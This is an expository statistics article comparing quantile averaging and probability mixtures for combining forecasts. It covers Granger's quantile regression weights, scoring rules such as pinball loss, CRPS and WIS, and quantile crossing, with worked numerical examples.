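# Combining quantile forecasts by weighted averages

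## Quantile forecasts and the two ways of averaging them

A quantile forecast gives a value that an uncertain quantity will be at or below with a stated probability. An epidemiologist forecasting next week's case count might publish 84 as the 5% quantile, 100 as the 50% quantile (the median) and 116 as the 95% quantile. Under this forecast, the count has a 5% chance of being at or below 84, a 50% chance of being at or below 100 and a 5% chance of exceeding 116. When several forecasters publish quantiles for the same quantity, users often want to combine them into a single forecast. The usual method is to average the forecasters' values at each probability level, sometimes giving some forecasters more weight than others.

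People combined single-number forecasts long before they combined quantile forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight, and to a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger that turned it into a field of research. With single numbers there is only one thing to average, but a probability forecast pairs values with probabilities, so one can average either the values at each probability or the probabilities at each value. The results differ, sometimes by a lot, and statisticians still disagree about which method to prefer.

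### Who asks for quantiles

Some decisions require only one quantile. Suppose a shop loses $9 for every unit of demand it cannot meet and $1 for every unsold unit. Its expected cost is lowest if it stocks the 90% quantile of demand, where the 10% chance of needing one more unit, times $9, equals the 90% chance of not needing it, times $1. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, mention this kind of stock ordering alongside call-centre staffing, epidemic planning and financial risk management. In risk management, value-at-risk is a quantile of a portfolio's losses.

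Other forecasts use quantiles because an expert can supply five numbers more easily than a whole probability distribution. Wang and colleagues note that the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles are a common choice.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of US deaths and hospital admissions from many research groups, chose quantiles largely because the alternative was impractical. Earlier influenza challenges had asked teams to assign probabilities to fixed bins. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) explains that this works only if the organisers can define sensible bins beforehand. In the pandemic, counts varied too much across places and weeks, and the teams were short of time. The Hub therefore asked for 23 quantiles: the median and the two ends of 11 central intervals. (A central 90% interval runs from the 5% to the 95%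 quantile.) For some targets it asked for only three intervals, according to *Mixture distributions for probabilistic forecasts of disease outbreaks* (2023), and the teams reported nothing about the range below the 1% quantile or above the 99% quantile. The format remained in use after the emergency. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) describes shared software that handles quantiles, among other formats, and supported over a dozen such hubs in 2024–2025.

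### Distributions and their quantiles

The forecasts being combined are called component forecasts, numbered i = 1, 2 and so on. Component i has a weight w_i, and the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Each component has a probability distribution with cumulative distribution function F_i(x), the probability that component i gives to an outcome of x or less, which rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The quantile at level q, Q_i(q), is the value of x at which F_i(x) reaches q. If F_i were flat at that level, a range of values would fit this definition, so Taylor and Meng assume that the functions are strictly increasing.

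Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two forecasts of a case count. Component 1 is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation (SD) 10, and component 2 is normal with mean 120 and SD 5. The 5% and 95% quantiles of a normal distribution lie 1.645 SDs below and above its mean, so the 90% interval runs from 83.6 to 116.4 for component 1 and from 111.8 to 128.2 for component 2. The intervals barely overlap, and component 2 is more certain, with an interval half as wide.

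### Averaging across and averaging down

Quantile averaging works at a fixed level q. The combined quantile is

Q(q) = w_1 Q_1(q) + w_2 Q_2(q) + …

The alternative, the mixture, works at a fixed value x. Its cumulative distribution function is

F(x) = w_1 F_1(x) + w_2 F_2(x) + …

The two methods can be compared on a chart of F_1 and F_2, with case counts on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. Quantile averaging works along a horizontal line. At height 0.95, the line meets F_1 at 116.4 and F_2 at 128.2, so with equal weights the combined 95% quantile is 122.3. The mixture works along a vertical line. At a count of 110, F_1 is 0.841 and F_2 is 0.023, so the mixture with equal weights gives a probability of 0.432 to a count of 110 or less. The methods are therefore called horizontal averaging and vertical averaging. Older literature also uses "Vincentization" for quantile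 averaging, after a 1912 work by Vincent, and "linear pool" or "linear opinion pool" for the mixture.

The difference also shows in simulation. Each draw from the mixture comes from a single component, chosen at random with probability w_i for component i, so half the draws come from the distribution around 100 and half from the one around 120. Each draw from the quantile average is the weighted average of the components' quantiles at a single random level q, so every draw combines both forecasts.

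Fixed weights keep the combined quantiles in order, because each Q_i rises with q and so does their weighted sum. Weights that change from level to level can break the order. If component 2 gets all the weight at the median and component 1 gets all of it at the 95% level, the combined median is 120, which is above the combined 95% quantile of 116.4. Statisticians call this incoherent result quantile crossing. Wang and colleagues list re-sorting the values afterwards among the remedies.

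Neither average is hard to compute from the full curves, but horizontal averaging is easier when forecasters publish only a few quantiles. It needs the components' values at the same level, which the forecasters have already supplied. Vertical averaging needs the heights of the curves at the same value, and forecasters who report at fixed levels almost never report the same values, so the curves have to be filled in first. In *Learning to forecast* (2022), an account of a university course built around a forecasting challenge, the instructors averaged quantiles and gave this as a practical reason. This convenience explains much of the habit of averaging quantiles, but it doesn't show which combined forecast is better.

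### The two averages of one pair of forecasts

If z is the standard normal quantile at level q (1.645 at the 95% level), component 1 has the quantile 100 + 10z and component 2 has 120 + 5z. With equal weights their average is 110 + 7.5z, the quantile of a normal distribution with mean 110 and SD 7.5. In any location-scale family, meaning a set of distributions that differ only by a shift and a stretch, quantile averaging likewise returns a member of the family, whose centre and spread are the averages of the components' centres and spreads. The SDs are averaged, not the variances. Howerton and colleagues give the rule for averaging variances in a table, which would make the SD 7.9, but their own figure has the correct 7.5.

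The mixture's variance includes the forecasters' disagreement, which quantile averaging discards. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, splits this variance into the average of the components' variances, which is the uncertainty the forecasters report, and the spread of their means around the combined mean, which is their disagreement. In the example, the average variance is (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5. Each mean lies 10 away from 110, which adds 100. The total variance is therefore 162.5, well over half of it from disagreement, and the SD is 12.7.

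| | Mean | SD | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 100 | 10 | 83.6 | 100 | 116.4 | 32.9 |
| Component 2 | 120 | 5 | 111.8 | 120 | 128.2 | 16.4 |
| Quantile average | 110 | 7.5 | 97.7 | 110 | 122.3 | 24.7 |
| Mixture | 110 | 12.7 | 87.2 | 113.3 | 126.5 | 39.3 |

The two combined forecasts always have the same mean. The mean of a distribution is the average of its quantiles over all levels, so averaging the quantiles averages the means, and the mean of a mixture is also the weighted average of its components' means. The forecasts differ in most other ways, and their medians are more than three cases apart. The mixture has two peaks, near 100 and near 120, with a shallow dip around 108. The quantile average has a single peak at 110, close to that dip, and its density there is about three times the mixture's.

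The 90% intervals from the quantile average and the mixture differ greatly. The quantile average's interval, 97.7 to 122.3, contains only about 63% of the mixture's probability, with roughly 20% below it and 17% above. The mixture's interval, 87.2 to 126.5, would contain about 98.5% of the probability if the quantile average were the true distribution.

### Measuring how good a forecast is

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval or below a stated quantile. A forecaster is calibrated if coverage equals the stated probability, overconfident if the intervals are too narrow, and underconfident if they are too wide. If 15 of a forecaster's twenty 90% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 75%, so the forecaster is overconfident. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distribution, regardless of the outcomes. Component 2, whose 90% interval is 16.4 wide, is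 sharper than component 1, whose 90% interval is 32.9 wide.

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, combined the two ideas into the single aim of making forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. One of their simulations shows why correct coverage is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer draws a mean from the standard normal distribution, then an outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and an SD of 1. A forecaster who knows the mean and forecasts accordingly has the right coverage at every level. So does one who ignores the mean and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and an SD of 1.41. The second forecaster's intervals are 41% wider, but no check of overall coverage would reveal the difference.

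Scores take both qualities into account. The pinball loss for a quantile forecast at level q is q times the shortfall if the outcome is above the forecast, and 1 − q times the excess if it is below. Component 1's 95% quantile is 116.4. If the count is 120, its loss is 0.95 × 3.6, or about 3.4; if the count is 110, its loss is 0.05 × 6.4, or about 0.3. The expected loss is smallest at the true quantile, which is also why the shop should stock up to its 90% quantile. The shop's costs were ten times the pinball loss at that level.

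The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends this to a whole distribution by averaging the pinball loss over all levels and doubling it. Lower is better. If the count is 110, component 1 scores 6.0. A point forecast of 100 would score 10, its absolute error, so component 1 scores better because its forecast is spread around 100.

The weighted interval score (WIS) is the counterpart of the CRPS for a forecast that consists of a median and a few intervals. With the usual weights, it is the average of the doubled pinball losses at the published levels. Equivalently, it adds up the widths of the intervals and penalties for outcomes that miss them. If component 1 had published only its median and its 90% interval, the three pinball losses for a count of 110 would be 1.3, 5.0 and 0.3, and the WIS would be 4.4. With three levels, the WIS only roughly approximates the CRPS of 6.0, but the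 approximation improves quickly as levels are added. In an example that Bracher and colleagues computed with the Hub's 11 intervals, the two scores differed visibly only in the extreme upper tail. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes the WIS as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

The WIS gives credit for being close to the outcome, which matters when judging combinations. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with mean 60 and a sharper one with mean 80 when the actual count is 190, far above both. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, and it slightly favours the more spread-out forecast with mean 60. The WIS favours the one with mean 80, by 87.8 to 103.9, because its quantiles lie closer to 190. If the counts were hospital beds, the forecast with mean 80 would have suggested preparing 128 beds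 for a bad case (its 95% quantile), against 118 for the other. Both are too few, but 128 leaves a smaller shortfall. The logarithmic score is also unavailable when forecasters publish only quantiles.

Either average can score better on a single outcome. If the count in the running example is 110, midway between the two forecasters' means, the quantile average has the better CRPS, 1.8 against 3.7 for the mixture. If the count is 120, the second forecaster's mean, the mixture scores better, with 4.9 against 6.4 for the quantile average.

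### Three positions

Researchers have taken three views of the averaged quantile. In 1989, Granger proposed treating the components' quantiles as inputs to a formula and fitting the weights to past outcomes. Wallis observed in 2011 that other researchers had not taken up this proposal. In *Combining Density and Interval Forecasts* (2005), Wallis proposed the mixture as the appropriate model of a combined forecast. Those who accept the mixture as the correct combination can treat an averaged quantile only as a substitute for the mixture's quantile. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl and colleagues defend quantile averaging as a combination in its own right, with the same mean as the mixture and a sharper distribution.

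## Granger's proposal to fit the weights of each quantile to past outcomes

Granger worked on combining single-number forecasts before he turned to quantiles. In 1963 the statistician Barnard compared two methods of forecasting airline traffic, and the plain average of the two beat both. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) used a weighted average and set the weights from each method's past errors. They wrote that most people pick the better forecast and discard the other, which loses information because the discarded forecast may use data or assumptions that the better one lacks.

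Suppose that two forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have SDs s_1 and s_2 and a correlation of r. If forecast 2 gets the weight k and forecast 1 gets 1 − k, the combined error has the smallest variance at

k = (s_1² − r s_1 s_2) / (s_1² + s_2² − 2r s_1 s_2)

At this weight, the variance is never larger than that of the better forecast. For two equally accurate forecasts, k is one half and the variance is (1 + r)/2 times that of either one, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a quarter.

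Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, re-examines one of the original examples, an index of gas, electricity and water output from 1950 to 1965. The squared errors add up to 263.3 for a linear trend and 84.4 for an exponential trend. Combining the two, with a weight of 0.16 on the linear forecast, lowers the total to 78.8. Much of this gain comes from opposite biases, since the exponential trend ran too high on average and the linear trend too low. When each forecast is first corrected by its own average past error, the exponential trend alone reaches 77.0, better than the combination.

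Bates and Granger made the weights sum to one because they assumed unbiased forecasts, and a weighted average of unbiased forecasts is also unbiased. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan dropped the assumption. They treated combination as an ordinary regression of outcomes on forecasts, with an intercept to correct for bias and unconstrained weights.

### The same regression at each probability level

Granger extended the idea to quantiles in a review twenty years after the original paper, *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* (1989). If forecasters A and B supply quantiles at level q, the combined quantile is

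Q(q) = a_1(q) Q_A(q) + a_2(q) Q_B(q)

Quantile regression finds the weights that would have given the smallest total pinball loss on past outcomes. The user fits the weights separately at each level, so forecaster A may have a large weight at the median and a small one at the 95% level. Later versions usually add an intercept, a_0(q). Quantile averaging with fixed weights is the special case with no intercept and the same non-negative weights, summing to one, at all levels.

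Using separate weights for each quantile makes sense if different forecasters predict different quantiles well. Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), in *Quantile combination*, give this reason for using separate weights to forecast US economic growth, where some indicators predict the mean well and others predict the tails better.

Granger, Halbert White and Mark Kamstra applied the approach to quantile estimates from ARCH models in *Interval forecasting*, also published in 1989. An ARCH model lets the variance change over time, predicting a higher variance, and so wider intervals, after large recent errors. Forecasters commonly convert the predicted SD into quantiles by assuming a normal distribution, which puts the 1% quantile 2.33 SDs below the mean. Financial returns often have more extreme values than a normal distribution implies. If the mean is zero, a regression weight of 1.2 on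 the ARCH quantile would move it to 2.79 SDs below, a distance fitted to the data. Quantile regression can therefore correct a single forecast as well as combine several.

### What the fit guarantees

The justification starts from the fact that the expected pinball loss is smallest at the true quantile. This follows from the same balance that set the shop's stock. Raising a forecast x slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − q if the outcome is below x, and reduces it at the rate q if the outcome is above x. The expected effects cancel when (1 − q)F(x) = q(1 − F(x)), or F(x) = q. Similarly, expected squared error is smallest at the mean, a parallel drawn in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)* (2017), which calls the pinball loss "tick loss".

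The possible combinations in the regression include each forecaster's own quantile. With an intercept of zero, weights of 1 and 0 give forecaster A's quantile, and weights of 0 and 1 give B's. The fitted combination has the smallest total loss on the past data, so on those data it can't do worse than A, B, their plain average, or any other average with fixed weights.

The intercept also ensures that about the right share of past outcomes lies below each fitted quantile. Suppose that a formula for the 90% quantile has left 85 of 100 past outcomes below it and 15 above. Raising the intercept by one unit, without passing any outcomes, adds 85 × 0.1 = 8.5 to the total loss and removes 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. The formula therefore did not minimize the loss, and the intercept should rise until about 90 outcomes lie below the formula. An exact match is usually impossible because a fitted formula passes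 through some of the outcomes, normally as many as it has coefficients. With two components, an intercept and 200 past outcomes, the fitted 95% quantile has three outcomes on it, at most 10 above it and between 187 and 190 below it.

Neither guarantee carries over to new data. Adding a worthless component, even a column of random numbers, can lower the loss on the data used for fitting but cannot raise it. With as many coefficients as outcomes, the formula would usually pass through every outcome with no loss. Setting all the weights to zero and fitting only an intercept gives the historical quantile of the outcomes, which has the right past coverage but ignores the forecasters. If conditions are stable and the record is long, the coefficients settle near those that minimise the expected loss, and the comparison with the components then holds for new outcomes too. A short record gives no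 such assurance, and quantiles in the far tails need the longest records. With 50 past outcomes, two components and an intercept, the fitted 99% quantile passes through three of the outcomes and lies above all the others.

Fuertes and Olmo (2013) call their regression-based combination of value-at-risk forecasts optimal because it has the correct out-of-sample coverage by construction. They add the qualification "ex post", which matters because the weights that give this coverage depend on the outcomes, even if the component forecasts were made before those outcomes were known.

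This argument treats the forecasters' quantiles as predictors, like rainfall in a regression for crop yields. It does not assume that the outcome comes from one of the forecasters' distributions or from a mixture of them. Wallis, by contrast, considers the mixture the appropriate model. Granger's regression is not guaranteed to beat the mixture's quantile, even on the past data, because that quantile is not in general a linear function of the components' quantiles.

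### Why the intercept matters

Taylor and Bunn (1998), in *Combining forecast quantiles using quantile regression*, show that if the intercept is dropped and the weights are made to sum to one, the combined quantile can be biased even when every component is unbiased. An unbiased quantile here is one with the right coverage, which quantile regression no longer guarantees without an intercept. They grant that the restriction has intuitive appeal. An average of unbiased point forecasts is unbiased, but this property does not carry over to quantiles.

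Averaged quantiles can have the wrong coverage because coverage depends on the whole distribution of the error, not only on its average. Averaging two forecasts cancels part of their errors, so the combined forecast tends to be closer to the outcome than either one. But averaging doesn't shrink the margins that the forecasters added for their own, larger errors. If two forecasters each correctly add a margin of 10, their average also has a margin of 10, although a smaller one would now be enough.

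Constrained fits are nevertheless common. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (2018), on electricity demand, fits separate weights at each level by pinball loss, but requires them to be non-negative and sum to one, and leaves out the intercept. The fitted combination's pinball loss on the past data is still no higher than any component's, because giving all the weight to one component satisfies the constraints. The constrained fit loses the coverage guarantee, but it has less freedom to fit noise, and its combined quantile always lies between the lowest and highest of the components' quantiles. By contrast, *Modelling uncertainty in financial tail risk* (2021) keeps the intercept and re-estimates the coefficients for each new forecast, using a moving window of past data.

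### Two forecasters with different information

A small example shows how much the constraints can worsen the combined forecast. Let the outcome be Y = X_1 + X_2 + e, where the three terms are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. Forecaster 1 sees only X_1, and forecaster 2 sees only X_2. Since X_2 + e has mean 0 and variance 2, the correct forecast for forecaster 1 is a normal distribution with mean X_1 and variance 2. Its quantile at level q is X_1 + √2 z, where z is the standard normal quantile at that level. Similarly, forecaster 2 correctly reports X_2 + √2 z. Both forecasters are calibrated at every level.

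With equal weights, quantile averaging gives (X_1 + X_2)/2 + √2 z. This forecast has variance 2, but the error around its centre, (X_1 + X_2)/2 + e, has variance 1.5. The combined forecast is therefore underconfident even though both forecasters are calibrated, and its 90% interval contains the outcome about 94% of the time. The mixture would be even wider, because it adds the forecasters' disagreement to the variance of 2 that each reports.

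Other weights that sum to one don't help. If forecaster 1 gets weight w, the error variance is 1 + w² + (1 − w)², which equals 2 only when w is 0 or 1. The combined forecast is underconfident whenever both weights are positive and overconfident whenever one is negative. More data wouldn't help either, because the pinball loss under these constraints is smallest at equal weights, where the coverage is furthest above its stated value.

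Someone who saw both X_1 and X_2 would forecast a normal distribution with mean X_1 + X_2 and variance 1, whose quantile is X_1 + X_2 + z. Adding the two reported quantiles, each with a weight of 1, gives X_1 + X_2 + 2√2 z. This differs from the ideal quantile by (2√2 − 1)z, which is constant at any given level, so an intercept of z(1 − 2√2) corrects it. At the 95% level, z is 1.645 and the intercept is −3.01. Given enough data, the unconstrained regression therefore recovers the ideal quantile exactly, although neither forecaster had enough information to report it.

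| Forecast | 95% quantile | Width of 90% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected pinball loss at 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 alone | X_1 + 2.33 | 4.65 | 90% | 0.146 |
| Quantile average | (X_1 + X_2)/2 + 2.33 | 4.65 | 94% | 0.130 |
| Quantile average with fitted intercept | (X_1 + X_2)/2 + 2.01 | 4.03 | 90% | 0.126 |
| Unconstrained regression | X_1 + X_2 + 1.64 | 3.29 | 90% | 0.103 |

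The intercept alone corrects the coverage but achieves only a small part of the possible reduction in loss. Most of the reduction comes from letting the weights sum to two. Suppose that X_1 and X_2 both equal 1. Each forecaster then has a median of 1, and so does any average of their forecasts, whether of quantiles or of probabilities. The ideal median is 2, because each forecaster has an independent reason to expect a high outcome and the two reasons should be added together.

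Granger had made this point about single-number forecasts in the 1989 review. In Granger's words, "aggregating forecasts is not the same as aggregating information sets". As Wallis recounts the argument, each of N forecasters knows some public information and one private piece. The best forecast from everything known is the public part plus all the private parts. Each forecaster reports the public part plus their own private part, so the average of the reports contains the whole public part but only 1/N of each private part.

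Granger's remedy is to add up the N forecasts and subtract N − 1 times a forecast made from the public information alone. The example has no public information about the mean, so nothing is subtracted and the weights are 1 and 1. If there were public information, and a forecast made from it were combined with the two private ones, the weights on the means would be 1, 1 and −1. These weights sum to one, but any rule that requires non-negative weights excludes them.

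The loss of private information occurs in real forecasts. Wallis cites Crowe's finding that averages of professional forecasts of economic growth in 38 countries gave too much weight to public information. A correction estimated on data from 1989–2006 would have cut the root mean squared error of the 2007 and 2008 forecasts by about 5%. That is far less than the 29% by which the ideal forecast beats a single forecaster in the two-signal example, where the forecasters share no information about the outcome and the weights are known exactly.

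The example also favors the regression because the weights are 1 and 1 at every level, and only the intercept changes with q. Clements sketches the general result that nearly all loss functions lead to the same weights, and differ only in the constant, when outcomes and forecasts are jointly normal or have a similar symmetry. Fitting new weights at each level would then add noise for no benefit.

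The constant can remove the excess margin only because the margin never changes. If X_1, X_2 and e are all multiplied by a volatility that everyone knows and that varies from week to week, the excess margin varies too, and no constant can remove it. The weight on a quantile scales both the forecaster's centre and spread, but here the centre needs a weight of 1 and the spread a weight of about 0.35. A formula that also used the forecasters' medians could weight the two separately and would again recover the ideal quantile. Wang and colleagues describe a related method, by Fakoor and others, in which the weights depend on pairs of levels.

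### Testing whether a forecast is redundant

Wallis's remark that nobody had taken up the quantile proposal was too sweeping by 2011. Researchers in financial risk management, where every trading day adds an outcome, had already turned the proposal into a test. Giacomini and Komunjer (2005), in *Evaluation and combination of conditional quantile forecasts*, asked when one quantile forecast makes another redundant, or "encompasses" it.

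If forecast A contains everything useful in forecast B, the best combination gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0. The test estimates the weights by regression and checks whether they differ from those values by more than chance would explain. One can then swap A and B and repeat the test. If the data reject both hypotheses, each forecast contains useful information that the other lacks, and the estimated weights provide a way to combine them. In the two-signal example the true weights are 1 and 1, so a long enough record would reject both hypotheses. If forecaster 2 had seen both signals, the weights would be 0 and 1, and forecaster 1 would be redundant despite being perfectly calibrated.

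Giacomini and Komunjer judge the forecasts by their expected loss given what was known when the forecasts were made, not by the average over all days. For example, actual losses might exceed a forecast 95% quantile of daily losses on 15% of turbulent days and hardly ever on calm ones. If the exceedances came to 5% over a year, the forecast would pass a check of overall coverage, but anyone who knew that the markets were turbulent could have improved it. In the earlier working paper, they link this approach to existing tests of whether a forecast has the right coverage in all conditions. They applied the published test, which also works when one model is a special case of another, to four popular value-at-risk models. Fuertes and Olmo later based a similar test on their own combination.

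A failure to reject is weaker evidence. When few outcomes fall beyond a 99% quantile, the estimated weights are so imprecise that the data may be compatible both with A making B redundant and with B making A redundant. The sensible conclusion is then that the record is too short to distinguish these two cases.

### Records, levels and crossing

The method requires past forecasts with known outcomes, in which the same forecasters predicted the same kind of quantity, equally far ahead and at the same quantile levels. A bank's risk models can provide thousands of trading days of such data. A panel of experts answering a one-off question has none, and a forecasting hub whose teams join, leave and revise their models has fewer usable weeks of data than the number it has run.

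Fitting separate weights at each level also requires many more coefficients. With ten components, 23 levels and an intercept at each level, there are 253 coefficients to estimate, whereas a single set of ten weights that sum to one has nine free values. Wang and colleagues say that weights are hardest to estimate in the tails, and they mention that an attempt to weight the levels of COVID-19 forecasts separately had no demonstrable benefit.

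Separate fits can also produce quantile crossing. Suppose that a forecaster's 90% quantile is always 10 above the median m. The regression for the median returns m itself, and the regression for the 90% level returns 30 + 0.8(m + 10), or 38 + 0.8m. When m is 100, the fitted quantiles are 100 and 118. But the fitted median rises faster with m and exceeds the fitted 90% quantile once m is above 190. When m is 200, the fitted median is 200 and the fitted 90% quantile is 198. If past forecasts of the median ranged from 50 to 150, the fitted quantiles would not have crossed for any of them. Any two straight lines with different slopes cross somewhere, but this is a problem only if they cross within the range of forecasts that matter.

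Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, explain that quantiles may cross because the formula is wrong, as when a straight line is used to approximate a curve, or because the estimates are noisy even though the formula is adequate. They fix this by sorting the fitted values into increasing order. In the example, sorting makes the median 198 and the 90% quantile 200. They prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true quantile curve than the original was.

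Sorting also lowers the total pinball loss across the levels, whatever the outcome. If the outcome is 210, the loss before sorting is 0.5 × 10 + 0.9 × 12 = 15.8, and after sorting it is 0.5 × 12 + 0.9 × 10 = 15.0. If the outcome is 190, the loss falls from 5.8 to 5.0. The reduction is always 0.8, the size of the crossing (2) times the difference between the levels (0.4). The loss at a single level can still rise, as it does for the median when the outcome is 210. A small drawback is that the sorted values no longer follow one linear formula at each level, so the regression's guarantee of past coverage may not hold exactly.

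Other repairs prevent the crossing during the fit. One can estimate all the levels together and require them to stay in order, or assume a location-scale family, which keeps them in order automatically but may not suit the data. Sorting is simpler and works on the output of any method, but it doesn't correct a bad formula. When the forecaster's median rises from 100 to 200 and the reported gap between the median and the 90% quantile stays at 10, the gap after sorting falls from 18 to 2. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend starting with a formula flexible enough to follow the true quantiles closely, which often avoids the crossing that a wrong formula causes.

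## The case for the mixture as the correct combination

The case for the mixture starts from an account of how the components relate to the outcome, which Granger's regression does not need. An interval forecast implies a distribution. A forecaster who gives 83.6 to 116.4 as a 90% interval must hold some distribution with 5% of its probability below 83.6 and 5% above 116.4. When Wallis proposed the mixture in 2005, he therefore advised combining the distributions first and then reading the combined interval off the result.

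In the running example, suppose that both forecasters' distributions are normal. The mean of component 1 is then the midpoint of its interval, 100, and its SD is the interval's width divided by 3.29, which is 10. The same steps give a mean of 120 and an SD of 5 for component 2. The combined 90% interval runs between the counts at which the average of the two cumulative distribution functions reaches 5% and 95%. No formula gives these counts, but a computer finds them quickly. If the mixture is the combined forecast, the interval between the averaged ends holds only 63% of its probability, not 90%.

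### When the mixture is exactly right

Suppose one of the components correctly describes how the outcome will arise, but nobody knows which, and w_i is the probability that it is component i. Then the probability of an outcome of x or less is the sum of w_i F_i(x), which is the mixture, so no other combination is correct. One can simulate the outcome by picking component i with probability w_i and drawing from it.

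Howerton and colleagues describe the components under this reading as alternative possible futures. Suppose component 1 is the forecast if schools stay closed next week, component 2 is the forecast if they reopen, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Each of the mixture's two peaks then corresponds to one of these outcomes, whereas a forecast centred on 110 would put the most probability on counts that are unlikely either way.

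The condition is hard to meet because each weight has to be the probability that its component is true, and that probability changes with the evidence. If the count is 110, where component 1 has a density of 0.024 and component 2 a density of 0.011, Bayes' rule raises the probability of component 1 from 50% to 69%. If the same component were true every week, a few more outcomes would usually show which one it was, and that component would get almost all the weight. Keeping the weights equal makes sense only if the true component is drawn at random each week, or if there are no past outcomes to learn from.

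When this mixture is exactly right, both forecasters' records make them look badly overconfident. If one of the two components is chosen at random each week, component 1's 90% interval contains 90% of the outcomes in the weeks when component 1 is true but only 24% in the other weeks, or 57% overall. Component 2's 90% interval contains 51% overall.

Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives a reason to use the mixture that does not require any component to be true. The distance between two distributions implied by the CRPS adds up the squared vertical gaps between their cumulative distribution functions. At each x, the mean of the components' functions has the smallest average squared gap to them. The mixture's function is that mean, so the mixture is the distribution closest, on average, to its components. Krüger proves the same for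 a family of scores. This is a good argument if the aim is to represent a consensus, but it depends on measuring the gaps vertically. Using squared horizontal gaps, between quantiles, would make the quantile average the closest distribution instead.

Krüger also shows that the mixture's CRPS is lower than the weighted average of its components' scores by an amount that does not depend on the outcome, which is 3.0 in the running example. If the count is 110, the components score 6.0 and 7.3 and the mixture scores 3.7. If the count is 120, they score 14.5 and 1.2 and the mixture scores 4.9. The quantile average also never scores worse than the weighted average of the components' scores, because the pinball loss of an average of two values is at most the average of their losses. But its improvement varies with the outcome, from 4.9 at a count of 110 to 1.4 at 120.

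### Uncertainty and disagreement

The two-step draw also shows why the mixture's variance splits into reported uncertainty and disagreement. Let component i have mean μ_i and SD σ_i, and let μ be the weighted average of the means. If the outcome comes from component i, its distance from μ is its distance from μ_i plus a fixed shift of μ_i − μ. The expected square of that distance is σ_i² + (μ_i − μ)², since the cross term averages zero. Averaging over the components gives

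σ² = [w_1 σ_1² + w_2 σ_2² + …] + [w_1 (μ_1 − μ)² + w_2 (μ_2 − μ)² + …]

The first bracket is the uncertainty and the second is the disagreement. With two components, the disagreement simplifies to w_1 w_2 (μ_1 − μ_2)². In the running example, raising component 1's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers it from 100 to 0.16 × 400 = 64. Because the gap between the means is squared, moderate disagreement adds little. If the means were 100 and 105, with equal weights, the disagreement would be 6.25, a tenth of the average variance of 62.5.

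Disagreement among forecasters and their average individual uncertainty are not interchangeable, since forecasters may all expect the same value and all be very unsure of it. Zarnowitz and Lambros compared the two in US survey forecasts from 1969 to 1981. The SD of the point forecasts across forecasters was generally smaller than the average SD of the forecasters' own distributions, particularly at short horizons, so using disagreement to measure uncertainty would have understated it.

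Disagreement can nevertheless account for about half of the mixture's uncertainty at times. Krüger mixed two forecasts of US inflation, one from a survey of forecasters and one from a statistical model. In forecasts for the current quarter, disagreement made up on average 7% of the mixture's uncertainty, measured by its expected score, but 47% in the last quarter of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. The survey forecast was lower than the model's in both quarters, and the outcomes supported it. The survey's participants were better informed because they had seen news of the crisis during the quarter, which was not in the model's data, but the mixture still treated the two forecasts as alternative futures.

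### Averaged histograms

Economists were publishing mixtures long before Wallis wrote. In December 1968 the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research began a quarterly survey in which forecasters gave, among other things, the probabilities that growth in output and prices would fall in fixed ranges. Zarnowitz (1968), in *The New ASA–NBER Survey of Forecasts by Economic Statisticians*, printed the average probabilities from 89 forecasters. On average, they gave a 41.6% chance that prices would rise by 3.0% to 3.9% between 1968 and 1969, and a 21.7% chance that they would rise by 4.0% to 4.9%. Averaging the forecasters' probabilities for each range gives a mixture with equal weights.

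The survey continues as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Knüppel and Krüger note in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool* that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia still combines the distributions this way and that the European Central Bank does something similar. Wallis contrasted this unbroken practice with the apparent neglect of Granger's quantile methods.

However, long use is weak evidence that the mixture is the better combination. Zarnowitz offered no argument for averaging the probabilities and did not discuss an alternative. Averaging probabilities is easy when everyone reports on the same ranges, just as averaging quantiles is easy when everyone reports at the same levels.

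### Two intervals with the same centre

To show what goes wrong when one averages the endpoints of intervals, Wallis uses two equally weighted normal components. Both have mean 0, and their variances are 1 and 4.

| | 50% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Component with variance 1 | ±0.67 | ±1.64 |
| Component with variance 4 | ±1.35 | ±3.29 |
| Average of the two | ±1.01 | ±2.47 |
| Share of the mixture's probability inside the average | 54% | 88% |
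| The mixture's own interval | ±0.92 | ±2.62 |
| Weight on the narrow component that would reproduce it | 0.64 | 0.41 |

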